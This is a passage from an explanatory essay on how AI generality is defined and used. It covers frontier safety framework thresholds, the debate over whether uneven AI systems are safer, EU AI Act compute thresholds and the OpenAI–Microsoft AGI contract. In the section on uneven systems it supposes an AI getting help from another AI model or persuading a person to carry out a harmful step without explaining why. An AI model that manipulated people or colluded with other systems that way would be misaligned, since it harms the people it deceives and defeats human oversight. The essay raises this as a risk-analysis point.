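Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much 18 mental abilities, including forms of memory, planning and social understanding, mattered to their work. Workplace activities in different fields drew on much the same core of abilities. If current AI is weak at one of these, that weakness could protect many occupations from automation, and a developer who fixed it could expose them all at once. An AI with uneven abilities might then cause the sudden replacement that Morris and colleagues expect from one with even abilities. But the employees rated only the relative importance of each ability, so the study can't show how good an AI would have to be at any of them to do the work.

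### Thresholds for one danger at a time

AI companies' safety rules don't depend on a model reaching AGI. In a frontier safety framework, a company describes how it will manage risks as its models become more capable, often by committing to extra precautions once a model reaches a certain threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Morris and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use their frameworks to look for high levels of particular capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

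These thresholds led several companies to release models with additional safeguards in 2025, because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems at the time still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. That weakness was irrelevant to the decision to add safeguards, because a person trying to make a weapon would not need a model's help with counting.

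Some frameworks also have a threshold for AI research, because a company whose models speed up its own research may reach the other thresholds sooner than it expects. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, reads Anthropic's policy and METR's findings to mean that the company has now passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

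The asymmetry objection supports separate thresholds. A model that fails a test of generality may still be superhuman at finding flaws in software, so a rule that applied only to AGI would take effect too late. But separate thresholds cover only the dangers someone thought to list. Morris and colleagues describe how an unexpected jump in a model's ability to find software flaws could endanger power grids or banks before anyone had strengthened their defences. They recommend also tracking a system's weakest abilities, because a rise in general competence makes new dangerous strengths more likely.

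### Is an uneven system safer?

Morris and colleagues give versions of the arguments on both sides. An uneven system may be safer because it can't carry out a complicated plan by itself. Attacking a computer network or planning a biological attack takes reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge, and a system that lacks one of these needs help from people, who can notice what it is doing and stop it.

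An uneven system may also be more dangerous, because it can be powerful but lack the common sense to act safely. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem". A system that excels at programming but understands context poorly might follow a narrow instruction without anticipating the damage. Users make this worse when they assume from its strengths that it is competent at everything.

Asking who supplies the missing ability resolves much of the disagreement. The table uses invented numbers for a harmful plan that works only if all five of its steps succeed, with each step's chance of success independent of the others. The uneven system is excellent at four steps and hopeless at the fifth, while the even system is fairly good at all five. The last row adds a malicious person who has a 90% chance of completing the fifth step.

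| | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at each step | 95% on four, 5% on the fifth | 70% on all five |
| Whole plan, system alone | 4% | 17% |
| Whole plan, with a person doing the fifth step | 73% | 22% |

The even system is about four times as likely as the uneven one to succeed alone, but the uneven system is more than three times as likely to succeed with an accomplice. Unevenness is therefore some protection against a system that acts without human help, but little protection against people who misuse it. The first protection weakens if the system can get help from another AI model with different strengths, or can persuade someone to perform the missing step without explaining why.

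The accidents that worry Morris and colleagues fit neither row, because they don't require a harmful plan. A system can do damage by performing a single step very well in the wrong circumstances. Guarding against this requires knowing where the system is weak, which is another reason to publish its whole profile.

### "Significant generality" in EU law

The EU's AI Act refers to generality, but it requires much less than AGI. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't say how many tasks make a wide range, and it sets no human baseline for competence. It also sets no minimum for a model's weakest ability, so being weak at some tasks doesn't exempt a model.

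In July 2025, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) to make the definition easier to apply. The guidelines use training computation as a stand-in for generality and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier draft had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

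This is still a low threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that 10²³ FLOP is roughly what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The largest of the eight reference models the Commission looked at had 3.8 billion parameters. Models of that size are far weaker than the ones people debate calling AGI.

Computation is an imperfect stand-in for generality, because a developer can use a great deal of it on a single skill. The European Commission's *General FAQ* therefore allows a model above the threshold to fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, and one below it to fall inside if it is general enough. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) lists weather modelling among the guidelines' examples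 of task-specific models that are likely to fall outside. The guidelines also exclude large models trained only to transcribe speech. These are a clearer example, because they generate language and so can meet both parts of the usual criterion, but are excluded purely because they do one kind of thing.

A superhuman Go program would be outside for the same reason, however much computation went into it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, so legal duties can still apply to a narrow system because of how someone uses it.

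Technology's Legal Edge points out that "significant generality" is undefined, which leaves companies to judge doubtful cases for themselves. For example, a model for reading medical images that also drafts reports and answers patients' questions could count as one product with three functions or as a model with a wide range of tasks. The vagueness is probably deliberate, since a fixed list of tasks would soon be out of date. It makes little difference to the best-known language models, which meet any reasonable definition.

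The Act has a second level for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Developers of these models have additional duties, including evaluating the models and reducing the risks. Here, too, the classification depends on how capable a model is, not on whether it matches a human being.

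The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and some other parts won't apply until 2028. The Parliament's October 2026 summary still describes general-purpose models as regulated according to their capabilities.

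### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once attached legal consequences to AGI itself. Under their original partnership, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as systems capable of earning OpenAI's early investors about $100 billion in profit. A narrow system could meet that definition if it sold well enough, because the definition measures commercial success rather than breadth. It would also exclude a general system that cost too much to run.

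OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, but OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI.

In April 2026, they changed the terms again so that OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a maximum total, regardless of its technological progress. The payments therefore no longer depended on whether Greg Brockman was right when he said in September that "we're there".
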